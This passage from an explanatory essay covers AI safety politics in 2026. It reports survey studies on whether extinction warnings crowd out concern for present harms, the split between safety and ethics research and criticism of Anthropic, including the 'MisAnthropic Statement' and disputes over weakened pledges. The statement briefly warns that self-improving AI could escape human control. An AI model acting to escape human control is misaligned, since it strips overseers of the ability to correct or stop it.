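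If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
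| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The frightening headlines made readers more worried about existential harm. Only one of the figures for present harm was negative, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The effect did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

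This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or false information, at least during a short online survey. It is much weaker evidence about governments and foundations, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, while legislators have limited time and donors have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

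*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers to show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work mostly in separate groups. Ethics researchers complain of "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until speculative dangers are dealt with. Some safety researchers reply that criticism of whole social systems is hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. Foundations can fund both fields, but the two compete for money from donors who are choosing between them.

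Companies have reason to emphasize future dangers over present ones, because warning about a system they have not built yet gives nobody grounds to sue over the one they sell. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, says that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected ordinary failures such as chatbot errors. Meanwhile, people have used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data.

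### "Not a safe AI company"

The deepest division within the movement is now over the AI companies. Members had helped to start Anthropic, invested in it and gone to work there because they believed that careful people should be among those building the most powerful systems. Others thought this was a rationalisation for joining the race to build them, and by 2026 some of the company's staff agreed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in September that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety.

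On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff and of weakening its own pledges, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the center had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the center's newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, acknowledged that the center had led the effort and counted more than 1,000 signatures.

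Torres signed, and so did Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, whose ideas Torres has spent years attacking. Other signers included Max Tegmark, Huw Price and Thomas Dietterich, who had all helped make AI risk respectable in the 2010s, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

The wording allowed for this because the signatories object to "self-serving regulation", which an opponent of regulation can read as too much regulation and a safety campaigner as too little. The center's own complaint is that there is too little. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's charges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and advertises self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.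 As with the 2015 letter, the signatures show what people oppose more clearly than what they would do instead.

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it is running a "race to the top", in which a company that builds advanced AI responsibly pushes its rivals to do the same. He repeated this in October, when Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). Calvin was angry that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft AI law to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said policymakers had asked to see its published proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,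 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a draft is a starting point for negotiations, so a company that wants strong rules should not begin with weak ones.

Some evidence supports the idea of a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published policies for dangerous capabilities within a year of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. But if a leader relaxes its rules when rivals fail to keep up, competition is pushing standards down. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described such a retreat across the industry in July, and Tegmark pointed out that companies which used to prohibit most military work now seek it. Anthropic's supporters can answer that one company's pause achieves little if everyone else carries on, which is probably true but was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

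Investors paid more than $81 billion for Anthropic's shares the day after the statement appeared. Amodei announced on 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
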